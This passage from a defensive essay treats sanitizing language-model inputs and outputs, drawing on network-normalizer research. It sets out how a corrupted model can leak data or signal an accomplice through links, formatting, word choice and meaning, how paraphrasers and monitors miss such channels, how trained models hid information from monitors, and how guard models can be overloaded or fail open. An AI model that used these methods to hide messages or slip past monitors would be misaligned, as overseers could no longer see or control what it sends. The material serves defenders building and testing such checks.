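Fixed lists do not suit a research agent that has to open pages nobody anticipated. The software could instead allow only addresses that a search engine returned before the agent had access to private data. An attacker could still publish many pages in advance and have the agent encode data in its choice of which ones to visit. With 1,024 pages, each visit would carry 10 bits, which is much less than a freely chosen address could carry but enough to leak a short password over several visits.

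An approved list also does not ensure that an address is correct or useful. An attacker could mislead a model into sending the user to the wrong page on a genuine banking site, and the link would be allowed because its address is on the list.

### File names, tool arguments and formatting

A file name can carry as much information as a web address if someone outside can see it. Twenty free characters in the name of an uploaded report carry the same 120 bits. The software can avoid this by building the name from the document type and date, since most users need little more to find the file. If a user wants a descriptive name, the software can prompt them to type one.

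Typed fields in tool arguments limit both what an injection can affect and what can leak. A sanitizer can't reduce a search query or the body of an email to a few approved values, because the tool would be useless without free text. A builder can still restrict who receives that text.

Formatting can carry data even when it makes no visible difference. A Markdown list can use hyphens, asterisks or plus signs, and it usually looks the same on the screen. This choice can encode log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per list, which anyone who receives the raw Markdown can read. Extra spaces and alternative ways of writing bold text can carry data in the same way. A sanitizer can parse the Markdown and rewrite it in one standard style, which removes these choices without changing what the reader sees. It should leave code blocks unchanged, since indentation affects what a program does in some programming languages.

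## Hidden messages in the choice of words

A sanitizer can put an answer's links and formatting into one standard style, but there is no standard wording for its sentences, so a corrupted model can still signal to an accomplice through its choice of words. Handley and colleagues conceded that a normalizer can do little about such cooperation. Researchers have studied for decades how much a warden, who inspects the messages, can still do against it, and recent experiments have tested this on language models.

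### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed a problem about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. All their letters pass through a warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he notices a coded message, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that the story stood in for a real problem that was still secret. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to verify arms treaties. A sensor might be allowed to report the number of missiles but not their location, so each country had to work out how the other's equipment could be used to smuggle out forbidden data.

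One place to hide a message was the code that proves another message is genuine. Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes how this weakens protection against forgery. If the code provides r bits of protection, the sender can use l of them for a hidden message without affecting the open message, which leaves r − l bits of protection. With 20 bits, a random forgery has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Hiding 5 bits raises that chance to about 1 in 33,000.

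A warden can also reword the letters. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The censor could erase the sender's choice of words without knowing the code, by replacing the message with an equivalent one, as a normalizer does.

A warden who knows every set of equivalent expressions that the sender uses can close the channel by picking among them at random. But a hidden message can also depend on the content. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a short story that hides the message in which places the characters visit and in what order. To remove it, the warden would have to rewrite the plot.

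### What the proofs guarantee

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proved that two people who share a secret key can hide messages that no warden can detect in a reasonable amount of time. The sender drafts ordinary messages until one carries the next hidden bit under the key. Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

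The proof also assumes that the sender can draft as many independent messages as necessary. A language model can do this easily, but a human writer may be unable to, which is why Hopper and colleagues considered this assumption the weakest point.

If a warden cannot rely on detection, the remaining option is to alter every message. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive this too, provided that the alterations have a limit. Without a limit, the warden could replace each message with an unrelated one and destroy everything. Let δ be the greatest chance that an unrelated message could equally have led to the warden's altered version. If the hidden message has l bits and the sender repeats each one n times, then

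P(failure) ≤ l × δⁿ + ε,

where ε is the small chance of breaking the cryptography. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the sender repeats each of 100 bits five times, the first term is 100 × 0.1⁵ = 0.001. Hopper and colleagues thought the method impractical and offered it only as proof that robust steganography is possible.

A paraphraser that preserves meaning has this kind of limit, because two unrelated messages rarely mean the same thing. The proof therefore suggests that some hidden messages can survive any such paraphraser if the recipient can check whether two texts are related.

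The warden's task is easier when the sender and recipient share no key. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) found that the number of errors the warden then needs to introduce grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover, the ordinary material that hides the message. If 100 changes are enough for a cover of 10,000 words, about 1,000 are enough for a million words. The share of words changed falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, so spreading a message over a longer text makes it easier to destroy. This holds even if the warden has to make the changes at random.

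A warden can use this to prevent parties who don't already share a key from agreeing on one. But the law does not apply once both sides share a key, and an attacker who corrupts a model can install one at the same time.

### Rewriting everything or only what a detector flags

Rewriting every response is expensive and can damage legitimate text, so a builder may prefer gating, which means rewriting only the responses that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, compared the two approaches. They generated 160 harmless responses with two open models of about 7 billion parameters each, and tried to hide a message in every response in three ways:

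- steering the model's choice among its likeliest next tokens, which carried one bit per token;
- swapping synonyms, which carried one to four bits per response;
- adding invisible characters, which carried eight bits per response.

Before any defense was tested, each message was checked to confirm that it could be decoded exactly. Without this check, a failure of the hiding method would have looked like a success for the defense. The decoder had the shared codebook and settings but not the intended message. Of 480 planned messages, 423 passed, and most of the others failed because the response contained no suitable synonym. The main comparison uses the 104 responses in which all three methods worked.

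A model with 2 billion parameters then rewrote the text, with instructions to keep the meaning but change the words and sentence structure. A simple program deleted invisible characters instead. The detector combined 17 measurements, most of them based on the probability that two small models assigned to the text. One of the two was also the rewriting model. Dimgba and Williams tried a strict threshold, intended to flag only 1 percent of clean responses, and a more sensitive one. Invisible characters always triggered cleaning. The table shows the results, each out of 104.

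| Outcome | Always rewrite | Sensitive gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean responses altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The same rewriter stopped 103 synonym messages when it always ran, and only one behind the strict gate. The reason is simple arithmetic:

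P(stopped) = P(flagged) × P(destroyed if flagged).

Even a perfect rewriter would not have helped, because the detector missed nearly all of the synonym messages. The strict gate flagged one synonym message and one clean response, so an alarm was no evidence that a response had a message hidden in its synonyms. The gate still stopped half of all hidden messages because it did well on the other two channels, so a builder who looked only at the overall rate would not notice how poorly it did on synonyms.

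The sensitive gate stopped 72 messages hidden in the choice of synonyms, but it also altered a third of the clean responses, which is a serious burden for legitimate users. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the secret being protected. At four bits per response, an attacker would need at least 30 responses to leak a 120-bit password, but a single bit might reveal whether a company plans to accept an offer.

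Dimgba and Williams also tested an attacker who could react to failures over four rounds, with 48 of the responses and the sensitive gate. An attacker who kept the same method recovered 10 bits in each round. One who switched between token choices and synonyms after a failure went from 10 bits to 19, all of them from synonyms. This gain came from only six responses and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

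The attacker could only choose from a fixed list of methods, and for 28 of the 48 responses the list had just one synonym option. An attacker who could invent new methods might do better. The arithmetic of gating will carry over to current systems, but the exact rates may not, because the models were all small and none of the tests used provably undetectable steganography.

A failed decoding also does not prove that the rewriter erased all the hidden data, because a different decoder might recover more. After rewriting, the decoder still returned some bits from the token-choice messages, but 49.6 percent of the bits that could be compared were correct, about what random guessing would give.

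### Randomizing the defense

An attacker who can predict how a rewriter will change a text may be able to design a message that survives. Dimgba and Williams therefore tested a rewriter that chose its wording partly at random. It left synonym messages intact in 10 of 312 rewrites (3.2 percent), compared with 1 of 104 (1.0 percent) for the predictable version. In the four-round test, the attacker who switched methods recovered 20 bits per round against the random version and 19 against the predictable one. Neither result suggests that randomization helped.

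Network researchers have reported better results with a different kind of randomization. In *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2018), Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues built a sender and recipient that could use 50 covert channels in packet headers, and a warden with one blocking rule for each channel. The sender and recipient kept testing which channels were open. When the warden always applied the same 95 percent of its rules, their transfer took only 1 percent longer, because they soon found the few channels it left open.

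A dynamic warden applied only 40 percent of the rules at a time but chose a new random set every two seconds. The transfer then took about 25 percent longer than with the fixed rules. The sender and recipient also had to exchange up to 35 percent more packets, because channels they had found open kept closing.

The two studies are compatible because they randomized different things. The dynamic warden changed which channels it closed. Dimgba and Williams's rewriter changed only its wording, and responses that the detector missed passed unchanged.

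A closer equivalent of the dynamic warden would also rewrite a random share q of the unflagged responses. This would mostly slow the attacker down. With a code that tolerates missing pieces, a sender needs about 1/(1 − q) times as many responses, or 1.67 times as many if q is 0.4. Mazurczyk and colleagues calculate the same delay for a sender who uses only one channel against their dynamic warden. In their tests, too, all the hidden data eventually arrived, but the delay gave other defenses more time and traffic in which to detect the leak.

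### When the meaning carries the message

Rewriting every response still does not stop a message that lies in the meaning. Write m(x) for the meaning of a text x, and suppose the recipient reads the hidden message f(m(x)), which depends only on that meaning. A paraphraser r that preserves meaning satisfies m(r(x)) = m(x), and therefore

f(m(r(x))) = f(m(x)).

The recipient gets the same hidden message from the paraphrase as from the original. Removing the message requires changing what the text means.

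In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarize loan applications and decide, from the summary alone, whether to accept each applicant. In their artificial data, the right decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality, which the summary never mentioned openly. The applicant's finances alone gave the right answer only about 70 percent of the time. After the researchers trained the model to hide the nationality in the summary in six different ways, it could decide correctly every time.

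The experiment used two paraphrasers. The mild one was told to keep all the details, and the thorough one was also told to disrupt every possible hidden channel. The table shows how often the model still decided correctly.

| What carried the nationality | Mild paraphraser | Thorough paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
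| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary discussed | 100% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the facts | 100% | 100% |

Neither paraphraser did much against the last two methods, which hid the message in the meaning of the text. The thorough paraphraser disrupted the other methods, but not always completely. In the third row, accuracy fell to 38 percent, so a recipient who reversed each answer would have been right 62 percent of the time.

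The thorough paraphraser replaced between 68 and 84 percent of the word pairs, and it damaged the facts in 16 percent of the summaries that a model checked. The two signals hidden in the meaning still survived. A sanitizer could do more by forcing every summary to cover the same fixed list of topics. It would then have to define the minimal requisite fidelity of a loan summary, which means deciding which facts the reader can do without.

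These experiments show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail in real use. Anwar and colleagues deliberately taught the model each hiding method. They note that a method that emerged on its own during training might be less consistent and easier to disrupt.

### Comparing two readers

Since the wording may give no sign of a hidden message, Anwar and colleagues propose looking for its effect on decisions. They give the same text Z to two readers. The Receiver may know the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Each reader does a task with and without the text. Write U for the best average score a reader can reach. The information that the reader can use is the improvement

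I(Z) = U(with Z) − U(without Z),

and the steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' improvements:

Δ = I_Receiver(Z) − I_Sentinel(Z).

A positive gap Δ means the text helps the Receiver more than it helps the Sentinel. Dividing Δ by the Receiver's improvement gives a normalized gap, which is the share of the useful information that only the Receiver can use.

In one experiment, a model learned to track a series of coin flips while using codewords for "heads" and "tails". Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of a second model, which knew only half of the codewords, by 37 points. The normalized gap was therefore

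1 − 37/52 ≈ 0.29.

The gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel knew none of the codewords and about zero when the Sentinel was an identical copy of the Receiver.

Other results fit the idea. The gap rose steadily as the researchers scrambled more of the words the Sentinel read. It fell when they made the Sentinel reason for longer, because the Sentinel then worked out the codewords more often. The gap was also positive for all six methods in the loan experiment, including the two that paraphrasing barely affected.

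The measure depends on a good choice of Sentinel, because one that is worse at the task can produce a gap even when nothing is hidden. In the loan experiment, the Sentinel did poorly on the summaries with coded headings, partly because their style was unfamiliar. When it rewrote them in its own style before using them, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 percent and the gap shrank.

The choice of task matters just as much. The researchers scrambled the words in solutions to mathematics problems but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer, but large when it was to find a remark they had inserted in words. An auditor who tests only for the answer may therefore miss the gap.

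The gap can also serve as a training target for a paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues trained one to reduce the gap without changing the Receiver's answers, and it nearly eliminated the gap by making the coded information readable to the Sentinel. A monitor can then inspect information that an ordinary paraphraser might have left hidden or destroyed.

These methods work best when a model writes notes that it will later read itself, because the builder can test the model as the Receiver. If the recipient is an attacker's accomplice, the builder usually cannot measure what that person learned. A model could also deliberately do badly on the test, or use the hidden information only after the test ends.

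### Traits that pass through training data

Text can also influence a model that doesn't decode it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that appears unrelated to the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the example of a "teacher" model that has the instruction "My favorite color is emerald" and generates sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains on the numbers but never receives the instruction. Subliminal learning has occurred if the student then becomes more likely to name emerald as its favorite color.

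A filter that searches the numbers for mentions of colors would find nothing to remove. Testing the student is also hard, because it may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* therefore measures how each teacher trait affects a set of student traits.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether a trait can also pass through faithful paraphrases. Both the teacher and the student were versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers used two automated judges, keyword filters and some manual checks to exclude paraphrases that revealed the trait. Two of the five traits still passed strongly to the student, two passed weakly, and one had no significant effect. The researchers could not completely rule out subtle differences in meaning between these paraphrases and neutral ones.

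A paraphraser may therefore pass its own traits to a model that later trains on the rewritten text. This experiment does not settle whether a paraphraser without a trait can remove one that is already in the text.

### Recomputing the model's choices

A provider can check for one type of hidden message without rewriting the output. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model uses random numbers to pick one. An attacker who controls this software can replace the random picks with choices that encode data, much like the token-choice method that Dimgba and Williams tested.

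*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by hiding them in the model's choice of words. The attacker can hide almost as many bits in a response as its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the choice of tokens is. If four tokens are equally likely at every step, each choice has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a response of 200 tokens could carry almost 400 hidden bits.

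To check for this, the provider can fix the random numbers in advance and have a trusted machine repeat the calculation. In principle, only one token is then correct at each step, which leaves no room for a hidden message. In practice, rounding differences between machines can make more than one token acceptable. If the checker accepts kᵢ tokens at step i, the response can carry at most

log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₙ

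hidden bits. If it accepts two tokens at 4 of the 200 steps and only one at all the others, the limit falls from almost 400 bits to 4.

A thief could spread the weights over a huge number of responses, so the provider has to keep checking, and false alarms become more likely with each check. A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate has a 63 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 independent uses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses anytime-valid tests, which keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring lasts.

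Recomputation cannot detect a hidden message that comes from the model itself. If an attacker has corrupted the weights, or an injected instruction tells the model which words to choose, the trusted machine will produce the same words and the check will pass. The checker also needs the weights and the random numbers, so a builder who uses another company's model must rely on that company to run the check.

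## Running and testing a sanitizer

A sanitizer has to be running to protect a system, so an attacker who cannot get past it may try to overload it or force it to restart. Handley and colleagues expected such attacks on normalizers and planned for them. Builders of language-model systems have to plan for similar failures and test that one cleaning rule does not undo another.

### Filling the memory

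Some normalizations need no memory. For example, a normalizer can remove an illegal option from a packet and then forget the packet. But to overwrite conflicting resent data with the first copy, it has to store that copy until the recipient acknowledges it. In a state exhaustion attack, the attacker makes the normalizer store more than its memory can hold. Handley and colleagues describe three kinds of flood:

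- requests to open large numbers of connections;
- packets that appear to belong to connections the normalizer has no record of;
- data sent as soon as a connection opens, without waiting for acknowledgments.

In their design, the normalizer monitors its own memory use and stores whatever it needs while there is room. When memory runs short, it triages, discarding records of connections that are not making progress and keeping the active ones. It also stops creating records for new connections until a machine inside the site has sent a packet on them. An outside attacker cannot easily fake that packet, so most of the flood takes up no memory. Some legitimate connections slow down in the meantime.

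Handley and colleagues tested their program by cutting 100,000 recorded packets into about 3 million fragments, averaging 36 bytes each, and shuffling them over longer and longer distances.

| Shuffling distance, in packets | Fragments processed per second | Complete packets produced per second | Packets held in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 299,670 | 9,989 | 70 |
| 500 | 245,640 | 8,188 | 133 |
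| 1,000 | 202,200 | 6,740 | 211 |
| 2,000 | 144,870 | 4,829 | 335 |

As the reordering grew, the cache held almost five times as many packets and the program's speed fell by half. Handley and colleagues concluded that the program could delay triage until a large share of the traffic was very badly fragmented. The program ran about 40 percent slower when every TCP packet was sent twice and it had to compare the copies.

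An attacker can also try to overload the normalizer's processor. This only delays packets, whereas exhausting the memory can let an ambiguity through. The delay is worst when the attacker has already filled the memory, because the normalizer then has more records to search. Handley and colleagues recommend hash tables, which take about the same time to search however many records they hold.

### Setting limits from ordinary traffic

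A designer who knows how much memory legitimate traffic needs can defend a normalizer's memory more precisely. Dharmapurikar and Paxson (2005), in *Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries*, measured this at five sites with between 3,000 and 50,000 machines. When a packet arrives before an earlier one, it leaves a gap in the stream, and a device reassembling the stream has to store the later data until the gap closes. Most gaps closed within a hundredth of a second. Storing the data for all open gaps at once never took more than 600 kilobytes at any site.

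Dharmapurikar and Paxson therefore set limits that honest traffic would rarely reach. Each connection could have one gap and store about 25 kilobytes, and each outside machine could have only one connection with a gap. An attacker then needs many machines to fill the memory. With 512 megabytes available, the number is roughly

512,000 ÷ 25 ≈ 20,000 machines.

If an attacker has more machines than that, the device makes room by discarding a randomly chosen block of stored data. A fixed rule would be riskier, because the attacker could learn it and protect their own data.

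If the device discards data that it has already forwarded to the target, an attacker can evade the monitor. The attacker fills the gap, and the target assembles an attack that the monitor never inspected in full. The device can prevent this by breaking the connection, but that would also disconnect honest users over a single late packet. In Dharmapurikar and Paxson's design, the device instead holds back the first two out-of-order packets. If it discards those, the target has not received them either, and the sender will send them again.

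The device releases all the packets when a third arrives, because TCP needs three signals from the recipient before it quickly resends a lost packet. At least 85 percent of the gaps in the recordings involved fewer than three stored packets, so most legitimate connections would lose only a little time. Dharmapurikar and Paxson estimate that breaking more than 100 legitimate connections a second would take over 100,000 machines, each sending 10 megabits per second.

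A normalizer can also save memory by storing a hash of the data, a short code calculated from it, instead of the data. It can then compare the hash of a resent segment with the stored one. This fails if the sender divides the data differently the second time, since a hash of bytes 1 to 100 can't check a segment with bytes 51 to 150. Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson (2008), in *Efficient and Robust TCP Stream Normalization*, found that 20 to 30 percent of resent segments did not line up with the originals. Their normalizer, RoboNorm, stores only hashes but still detects every inconsistency, and it needs between a tenth and a hundredth of the memory.

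Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi preferred to avoid reassembly altogether. In *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, they noted that products had to keep records of a million connections, which they considered a barrier at speeds above 10 gigabits per second.

### Restarting in the middle of a conversation

A normalizer that restarts loses its records, but the connections it was tracking continue. Handley and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. It comes up regularly because operators restart normalizers to change settings or recover wasted memory. An attacker might also crash the device, or keep a connection open until the next restart. The early protocol scrubber accepted only connections whose opening it had observed, so a restart would have broken every connection in progress.

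Handley and colleagues' solution uses keep-alives, small packets without data that a machine has to answer if the connection is open. After a restart, the normalizer may receive a packet from outside the site for a connection it has no record of. It removes the data, turns the packet into a keep-alive, forwards it and stores nothing. If the connection exists, the machine inside the site sends an acknowledgment, and the normalizer creates a record. The sender never gets an acknowledgment for the removed data, so it sends the data again. If the connection does not exist, an attacker who sent the packet has used up none of the normalizer's memory.

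The same trick helps a normalizer decide when to delete its record of a connection. A machine can end a TCP connection abruptly by sending a reset, but the reset may not arrive. An attacker could send one that expires before it reaches the target, wait for the normalizer to delete its record, and continue the connection unobserved. The normalizer therefore sends the target a keep-alive after every reset. If the target has closed the connection, it replies with its own reset, and the normalizer deletes the record only after receiving that reply.

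Probing cannot recover everything the normalizer needs. When two machines open a connection, they may agree to multiply all later values of the receive window by a fixed factor. They never repeat this factor, and without it the normalizer cannot determine which data the recipient will accept. The normalizer must either forbid the factor, which slows fast long-distance connections, or keep its records where a restart cannot erase them.

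Stored memory creates a similar problem for language models. Suppose an assistant saves notes about its user, and its developer adds a sanitizer in June. A note from May may contain an instruction that the assistant copied from a web page, and a sanitizer that checks only new text will never inspect it. The same thing happens whenever the developer adds a rule. How often this causes harm in practice is unclear, but the network solutions suggest some precautions:

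- clean stored text each time the model reads it, as well as when the system saves it;
- keep the original text, so that new rules can run on it;
- ask the user to confirm a remembered instruction, such as "always copy the accountant on invoices", before acting on it.

The system also has to record each note's source when it saves the note. Like the window factor, the source is hard to recover later, because the sentence about the accountant looks the same whether the user or a web page supplied it.

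### Failing open or closed

The operator of a protective component has to decide what happens when it fails. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure AI models describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes unfiltered. The response carries the usual success code, with an error message in a separate field. An application that does not check this field will treat the unfiltered answer like any other.

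This changes the effect of an overload, because a slow filter of this kind lets text through unchecked, whereas a slow normalizer holds up the traffic. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies attacks that make guard models do excessive computation. How much computation a language model does depends mainly on how many tokens it writes, so a guard that reasons in writing before it decides is an obvious target. Microsoft's filter uses classifiers, which may not be vulnerable to these attacks, but an ordinary flood of requests could still slow them down. A builder can limit how long a guard may reason, and should treat reaching the limit as a failure, not as approval of the text.

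Failing closed gives attackers a way to stop the service. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes attackers who add short, harmless-looking text to a template that users' requests pass through. The guard then flags safe requests, so the service rejects most of what its users send. Ptacek and Newsham warned in 1998 that an attacker could trigger a monitor's automatic countermeasures against legitimate users.

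If an email agent refuses to summarize an inbox whenever the guard flags something in it, anyone who knows the address can disable the agent with a single email that looks like an attack. It is better to leave out the flagged email, tell the user, and summarize the rest.

A sanitizer can also fail partway between open and closed. An agent whose guard has failed could still use trusted files to answer questions, but not send messages or make payments. Dharmapurikar and Paxson similarly let connections slow down before breaking any.

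### Long and divided inputs

An input can be too long for a guard model to read even when nobody is attacking the model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) lists the longest input that each of 14 prompt injection detectors can read at once. The limit is 512 tokens for ten of them, 1,024 for one and 2,048 for three. The study ran each detector as its documentation describes, which meant that ten of the 14 cut off whatever exceeded their limit and would have missed an instruction at the end of a long web page.

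The other four divide the text into segments and use the highest score. One of these detectors reads 1,024 tokens at a time and moves forward 768, so that neighboring segments overlap. With a segment length of W and a step of s, any passage of up to

W − s + 1 = 1,024 − 768 + 1 = 257 tokens

appears whole in at least one segment. This protects against an instruction that happens to cross a boundary, but not against one whose parts are far apart. *Prompt Overflow*, which contrasts a guard limited to 512 tokens with a main model that accepts 400,000, found that even overlapping segments missed instructions spread thinly over a long prompt.

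Dividing the text also increases false alarms. A prompt of 400,000 tokens fills 782 segments of 512 tokens. If the guard wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^782 ≈ 54 percent.

The same problem arises when an attacker splits an instruction across documents or turns of a conversation. A guard that checks each message as it arrives no longer has the earlier ones, but the main model does. Dharmapurikar and Paxson's rule for discarded packets suggests that the main model should not keep text that the guard can no longer take into account. A builder could shorten the conversation to what the guard can read, use a guard that can read more text, or restrict the agent's tools once the conversation grows too long to check. Each of these options costs money or makes the agent less useful.

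### Checking text as the model writes it

Most chat programs display an answer while the model is still writing it, so developers have to decide how much text a sanitizer should hold back. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two settings. By default, the service collects a chunk of text, checks it and then displays it. With the asynchronous setting, it displays every token immediately and checks the text afterwards. If it finds a forbidden passage, it sends a warning within about 1,000 characters of it, and Microsoft advises developers to remove the passage from the screen.

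In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song. The filter stops the answer with a warning that covers almost 1,000 characters, much of which the user could already have read. Late removal may be acceptable for lyrics, but it does not stop leaks through image addresses, because the browser may request the image before the program deletes its address.

How much text a sanitizer must hold back depends on what it is looking for. To catch a forbidden string of n characters, it needs to hold back at most n − 1, so two are enough for "phf". For an ordinary Markdown link, it can wait until the link is complete. A reference-style link may give its address at the end of the answer, so the sanitizer must either wait until then or not display such links. To remove hidden messages by rewriting the answer, it must wait for at least whole sentences.

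### Testing one rule at a time

Testing a normalizer is awkward because most of its rules apply to traffic that hardly ever occurs. Handley and colleagues captured odd packets from real networks and generated others with attack tools, but for most rules they found no examples. They wrote an editor for recorded traffic, called NetDuDE, and used it to create the missing cases by changing ordinary recordings. They then tested each rule in three steps:

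1. Run the edited recording through the normalizer and check by hand that the rule had the intended effect.
2. Run the output through the normalizer again and check that nothing changes.
3. Save the input and output in a library, and repeat all the saved tests automatically after every change to the program.

The library shows when a change to one rule breaks another. The same procedure works for text. To test a rule about invisible characters, a builder can put one zero-width space inside a word of an ordinary English document. The builder should pair each such case with harmless text that must come out unchanged, such as a Persian word that needs its zero-width non-joiner, because otherwise a sanitizer that deleted everything would pass.

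### Deletion and order

The second pass catches filters that create the string they are supposed to remove. For example, if a sanitizer deletes "abc" from "ababcc", the remaining letters spell "abc". The second pass deletes that too, so the output changes and the test fails.

Repeating the deletion until nothing changes fixes this but creates a way to overload the processor. An attacker can nest the string n times, as in "abababccc" for n = 3. Each pass removes only the innermost copy, so the sanitizer has to process

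3n + 3(n − 1) + … + 3 = 3n(n + 1)/2

characters. For a text of 300,000 characters, that is about 15 billion. A better program examines the end of its output after every letter it writes and deletes "abc" as soon as it appears there. This takes a single pass and can never leave the string behind. Alternatively, the sanitizer can replace the string with a visible symbol.

Rules that work on their own can still fail in combination. Let F be a filter that removes "phf", repeating until none is left, and let N be NFKC normalization, which turns circled letters into plain ones. If someone writes "phf" in circled letters, the order of the two steps matters:

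| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| F, then N | ⓟⓗⓕ | phf |
| N, then F | phf | Nothing |

If the filter runs before normalization, normalization creates the string that the filter should have removed. The filter (F) and normalization (N) each pass the second-pass test alone, so a builder has to run the whole chain twice, not just each rule.

Normalizing before filtering is better than the reverse, but it is not sufficient either. If "phf" stands between an "e" and a separate accent, deleting it brings the two together, and the text is no longer normalized. The builder can normalize and filter again, or replace "phf" with a symbol that keeps them apart.

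A sanitizer that rewrites text with a language model will rarely pass this test exactly, because the wording may change with each pass. For a sanitizer that removes instructions, a builder can instead require that the second pass find nothing more to remove.

### Stating a property instead of listing attacks

A library of known attacks shows only whether a sanitizer stops those attacks, and attackers adapt. A stronger test states a property that should hold for every input, then has a program generate inputs and look for one that violates it. These properties would catch many of the failures described above:

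| Property | Mistake that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the output again changes nothing | A deletion creates a forbidden string |
| The output is the same however the text arrives in pieces | The filter misses a string that crosses a boundary |
| Untrusted text never produces a control token | The tokenizer alters the text after the filter has checked it |
| Every link that the display program finds is on the approved list | Two programs parse the answer differently |
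| Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the cleaning time | An attacker can overload the sanitizer |

The faulty rule that deletes "abc" fails on exactly two six-letter strings, "ababcc" and "aabcbc", and on nothing shorter. A program that tries random six-letter strings from the whole alphabet has about a 1 in 154 million chance of hitting one of them on each try. If it uses only the letters a, b and c, it can try all 1,093 strings of up to six letters and will find both. Longer strings could still fail, but testing every short one takes little computation and catches many simple mistakes.

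Differential fuzzing is useful when nobody knows the correct output in advance. It gives the same generated inputs to two programs and reports any disagreement. To test a link filter, a builder can start with a library of Markdown answers, change them at random, and compare the addresses that the filter and the display program find. Such a test might have revealed the reference-style links that Microsoft's filter missed in EchoLeak. When the two programs disagree, the fuzzer shortens the input while preserving the disagreement, and the short example can be added to the library. Differential fuzzing cannot detect a mistake that both programs share, so it works best alongside tests of stated properties.

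Passing a large number of random tests is weaker evidence than it seems. If n independent tests find no failure, the true failure rate p is probably below the value at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, a builder can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.03 percent of similar inputs would fail. But an attacker does not choose inputs at random, and even one failure in a million may be enough for someone who searches for it. Where a proof is possible, as with a tokenizer that cannot turn text into control tokens, it is worth more than any number of random tests.

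None of these tests can show whether a text still contains an instruction the user would not want the model to follow. To check for such instructions, a builder still has to rely on people and models that try to defeat the sanitizer.

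## What rewriting costs legitimate users

A sanitizer can pass every test and still harm honest users, because some rewrites change what people put in a message on purpose. Network engineers accepted several losses of this kind in 2001. Devices that remove whatever they don't recognize cause a larger harm, which took longer to appear, by making it hard to introduce anything new.

### Lost features and lost speed

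Some of Handley and colleagues' rules change packets that are perfectly legal:

| Change | Attack it prevents | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a low TTL counter | A packet passes the monitor but expires before the target | Traceroute, and protection against packets that circle forever |
| Clear the "don't fragment" flag | A packet passes the monitor but is too large for a link inside the site | A way to find the best packet size |
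| Remove the factor that enlarges the receive window | After a restart, the normalizer cannot determine which data the target will accept | Speed on fast long-distance connections |
| Remove IP options | Machines inside the site interpret an option differently | Some diagnostic tools |

Computers use the "don't fragment" flag to find the largest packet a route can carry. They send a large packet with the flag set, and a router that cannot forward it whole returns an error. If the normalizer clears the flag, routers inside the site split the packet instead. The data still arrives, but splitting and reassembling it takes work, and losing one fragment means losing the whole packet. Handley and colleagues thought this would rarely be serious.

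Removing the window factor can cost much more. Without the factor, the 16-bit window lets a sender have at most 65,535 bytes on the way before it must wait for a reply. If a round trip takes a tenth of a second, the connection can carry at most

65,535 × 8 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 5.2 million bits per second,

which is about half a percent of a 1-gigabit link. Handley and colleagues expected sites with such traffic to switch this rule off.

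They also measured how much the checks slowed their program on a PC that cost less than $1,000. The packets were already in memory, so the figures leave out the time needed to receive and send them.

| Test traffic | Packets per second, copied only | Packets per second, all checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, mostly TCP | 727,270 | 101,000 |
| The same packets with UDP headers | 727,270 | 378,000 |
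| Small UDP packets | 1,015,600 | 626,400 |

For the recorded traffic, the time per packet rose from 1.4 to 9.9 microseconds. Most of the increase came from TCP, where the program has to keep a record of every connection. The program still handled 101,000 packets per second, or 397 megabits per second, which is enough for a site with a 100-megabit link in each direction.

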